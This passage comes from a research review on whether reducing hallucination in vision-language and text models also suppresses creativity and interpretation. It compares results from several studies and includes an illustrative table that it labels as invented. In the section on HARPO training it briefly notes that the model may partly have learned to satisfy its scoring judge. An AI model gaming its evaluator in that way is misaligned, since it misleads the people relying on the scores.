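On another set of photographs, recall fell by about one point for all three models because a rule stopped captions early once the image had little influence. Without that rule, GACD raised recall for all three and still reduced hallucination, though by less. For mPLUG-Owl2, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 59.2% to 52.3%, and recall rose from 75.8% to 78.0%. With the rule, the figures were 45.0% and 74.9%. A model can therefore hallucinate less while mentioning more of what is in the image,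 but the largest reduction in hallucination came with a small loss of recall.

This is good evidence that less hallucination doesn't have to mean less description, but it is weaker evidence about interpretation. Wang and colleagues note that GACD's benefit depends on how much a question relies on visual information, and that questions about relations need inference beyond what is visible. Reading a packed suitcase as a sign of separation depends on knowing what a packed suitcase can mean, so giving more weight to the image and less to background knowledge might even hurt that interpretation.

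A claim of "no loss" also depends on what researchers test. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (2026) evaluates its method with CHAIR, POPE and MME, a broader test of 14 perception and reasoning tasks. It concentrates on four of the MME tasks: existence, count, position and colour. A model could keep its scores on all these tests and still stop offering interpretations.

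### Does creativity go with hallucination?

Several researchers have suspected a deeper connection, in which the same associations that lead a model to invent an oven also lead it to interesting ideas. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *FlexAC Towards Flexible Control of Associative Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested this inside LLaVA-1.5. For each of 1,000 photographs, they collected an ordinary description and one full of imagined objects, which they got by blurring the image and asking for such objects. Subtracting the model's internal activity for the first from its activity for the second gave a direction, *v*. They could then push the model along it while it was writing:

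new activity = old activity + α × *v*

Raising α from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the hallucination score from about 38.8 to 53.6 and a creativity score from about 83 to 87.9. Lowering α reduced both scores. Changing the model's middle layers had the strongest effect, while changing the early or late layers had little.

In the creativity test, a model names nouns unrelated to the picture and scores higher the more distant they are from it. For a photograph of a snowboarder, "guitar" and "apple" score well. Interpretation is very different because it needs an idea that fits the visible objects but isn't one of them. For the kitchen, "giraffe" would probably score higher on this test than "separation".

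Yuan and colleagues also show an example closer to interpretation. In a creative task, the model wrote about "cypress trees" when they steered it towards faithfulness, and brought in "life and death" when they steered it towards association. This fits the worry that pressure against hallucination suppresses useful interpretation, but one example can't show how often that happens, or whether the theme suited the picture.

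*Results from text models*

Studies of text-only models have reached conflicting conclusions. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) found that the internal directions for creativity and hallucination are aligned, and that steering a model away from factuality generally improved its performance on two creativity tests. The paper calls this trade-off "a structural feature of how these models are built".

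Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, compared three ways of reducing hallucination and found that the effect on creativity depended on the method. They focused mainly on divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual ideas. In programming tasks, they measured it as the share of a solution's techniques that didn't appear in any of the human solutions. In stories, they measured how rarely sequences of words were repeated.

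| Method | How it works | Effect on divergent creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | Mostly rose, by 2–8% in stories and up to 12.5% in programming |
| DoLa | Favours words whose probability grows between earlier and later layers | Mostly fell, by up to 8% in stories |
| Retrieval | Adds relevant documents to the prompt | Little change; tested only on programming |

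Most of these effects are small, and a story can have varied wording without an original idea. Still, the results fit poorly with a simple rule that less hallucination means less creativity. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions make a model consider alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. If so, the same approach might help with paintings such as Delacroix's *Medea*, where the model never reconsidered its first reading.

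Training can also reward creativity and accuracy together. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models credit for good writing only if a scoring model judged the text free of hallucination. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the judged hallucination rate on one test fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while the score on a separate creative-writing test rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. The same scoring model measured the hallucination rate, so the trained model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Still, the result suggests that creativity and hallucination can be separated even if they share internal mechanisms. Steering along a single direction will change both, but training can change a model in many more ways.

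*Imagination that the prompt supports*

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a definition of imagination much closer to justified interpretation. In their benchmark, Whiteboard, a new idea gets full credit only if the prompt supports it. For example, if the task is to repair something with a fixed set of tools, an ingenious repair with those tools counts as imagination, but the model is penalized if the repair needs any other tool.

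Tang and colleagues gave the same 80 prompts to 79 text models, including 21 frontier models, and scored each answer for imagination and hallucination. On all 55 prompts with enough variation to analyse, more imaginative answers tended to have less hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because an unsupported idea can lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. But some negative correlations between particular types of imagination and hallucination remained after they adjusted for the shared parts of the scores and the models' general ability.

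Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination, but a comparison between models can't establish that. Suppose a weak model scores 40 for imagination and hallucinates in 30% of its answers, while a strong one scores 70 and hallucinates in 10%. If developers then train the strong model against hallucination, it might drop to 65 and 5%. The more imaginative model would still hallucinate less, even though the training had lowered its imagination score by five points. Still, good imagination probably doesn't require a high rate of hallucination, since the models in their comparison that scored higher for imagination generally hallucinated less.

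### Questions that need reasoning

Interpretation also depends on connecting what is visible with background knowledge. In *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) found that four methods for reducing hallucination improved LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of ordinary photographs but barely changed its performance on questions that needed reasoning or outside knowledge.

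The table shows scores from 1 to 5 on VaLLu, a set of 1,500 open-ended questions, mostly about academic subjects, charts and facts connected with a picture. GPT-4 gave the scores.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.63 | 3.45 |
| VCD | 1.55 | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| LURE | 2.03 | 2.64 | 3.48 |
| Woodpecker | 2.05 | 2.67 | 3.52 |
| VDGD | 2.64 | 3.16 | 3.67 |

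Most of the methods didn't help much, but only VCD did clear damage. It compares the model's predictions for the real image with its predictions for a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the real one. That should reduce guesses based on habit, but it could also reduce the use of knowledge that isn't in the picture. The damage nearly disappeared on Qwen2-VL, the best of these three models, and VCD improved all three on a test of university-level questions. These results don't show that pressure against hallucination generally makes reasoning worse.

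VDGD, Ghosh and colleagues' own method, did help. The model first describes the image, and the description goes in front of the question. While writing the answer, the method takes the most plausible next words and compares each with the description and question. A word *w* gets the penalty

penalty(*w*) = the smallest value of −log *p*ⱼ(*w*) over all positions *j*

where *p*ⱼ(*w*) is the probability that the model would have given *w* at position *j* in that text. A word that would have been likely somewhere in it gets a low penalty, even if it doesn't actually appear there.

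This method suits a question about a bar chart, where the answer should stay close to the facts. But for the kitchen image, the word "separation" might be unlikely at every point in a plain description of glasses and a suitcase, so the method could steer the model away from that word. Ghosh and colleagues also report cases in which a false description led to a false answer.

*Which steps to restrain*

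Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) divided this reasoning into ordinary steps and associative ones, in which the model makes a looser connection. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three people checked them. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the associative steps as in the ordinary ones.

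The method does restrain association, but it matters where the restraint applies. The results below are for PixelReasoner-7B. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Restraint | Captions with a hallucinated object | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary steps only | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| All steps | 16.1% | 61.4% |
| Associative steps only | 15.4% | 64.0% |
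| VCD instead | 19.8% | 61.9% |
| DoLa instead | 20.6% | 62.2% |

Restraining every step reduced hallucination but slightly lowered accuracy, while restraining only the associative steps reduced hallucination a little more and raised accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small, but Ma and colleagues also found improvements with the other two models they tried.

Associative steps can cause mistakes in maths problems, but interpreting a painting may require them. Their method finds these steps by checking how widely a word's support is spread across the image, and it makes words with widely spread support less probable. Support for an object is usually in one place, while support for a mood may be spread across the light, the posture of the figures and the empty space around them. The method could therefore suppress "desolate" as it would an invented object. Results on MathVista can't show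 whether that happens.

### Measuring interpretation before and after

Yuan and colleagues ran the closest study to a before-and-after test of interpretation. They applied two existing methods for reducing hallucination, VCD and VAF, to the model Qwen-VL. In the Creative Multimodal Understanding category of Creation-MMBench, VCD raised the model's score by 2.50 points, while VAF, which strengthens the influence of the image, lowered it by 4.17 points. Neither method changed Qwen-VL's rate of hallucination much. VAF reduced the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 40.6% to 38.0%, and VCD slightly increased it.

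The paper's own method, FlexAC, could reduce that share to 19.2%, and using it that way would have been a much better test. But the main comparison on Creation-MMBench used the setting that encourages association. That setting gained 6.11 points for creative understanding, so more association probably helped, at least by that benchmark's standards. The comparison doesn't show the effect of strong pressure in the other direction.

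Any such test also needs a measure that doesn't count every absent object as a mistake. In *VOPE*, Long, Shan and colleagues (2025) had models write captions, inferences and stories about photographs, then asked them whether each object they had mentioned was in the picture. If a model guesses that a child has just dropped a toy, then correctly answers that no toy is visible, the toy doesn't count as a hallucination. By this measure, "a woman has just left" would be acceptable for the kitchen if the model then answered that no woman was in the photograph.

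The models were not very good at keeping track of which objects they had imagined. Qwen3-VL later classified 36.6% of the objects in its stories as absent from the picture, but 30.5% of those were actually there. Long and colleagues found that existing methods against hallucination had little effect on such mistakes, so training a model to name fewer missing objects evidently doesn't teach it to tell which ones it has imagined.

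Tests of metaphor and art like those in earlier sections could fill the gap. Learning to interpret metaphors barely changed the MetaphorStar models' hallucination scores, which is already some evidence from the other direction. To test the reverse, researchers could ask one model about the same paintings before and after training it against hallucination, and have people count its supported and unsupported readings separately. The invented numbers below show why both counts are necessary.

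| Model | Supported readings | Unsupported readings | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After method A | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| After method B | 57 | 19 | 25% |

Both methods lower the share of unsupported readings to 25%. Method A removes 75% of the good readings in the process, while method B removes only 5%. The two could still score the same on object recall, because a caption can list the mother, the children and the dagger without mentioning fury.

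It would also be important to run the test on large current models, because most of the image models in these experiments are small and a few years old, and they interpret paintings poorly even without pressure. A stronger model might lose less, as Qwen2-VL did with VCD, or it might have more good interpretations to lose.

The wording of the request would matter too. A model that has stopped volunteering interpretations when asked to "describe this painting" may still give a good one when asked what the painting means. In that case training has changed its habits but not its ability, and an art student who knows to ask would lose very little. But a blind visitor who hears only "a woman in a cave with two children and a dagger" might not realise there was more to ask about.
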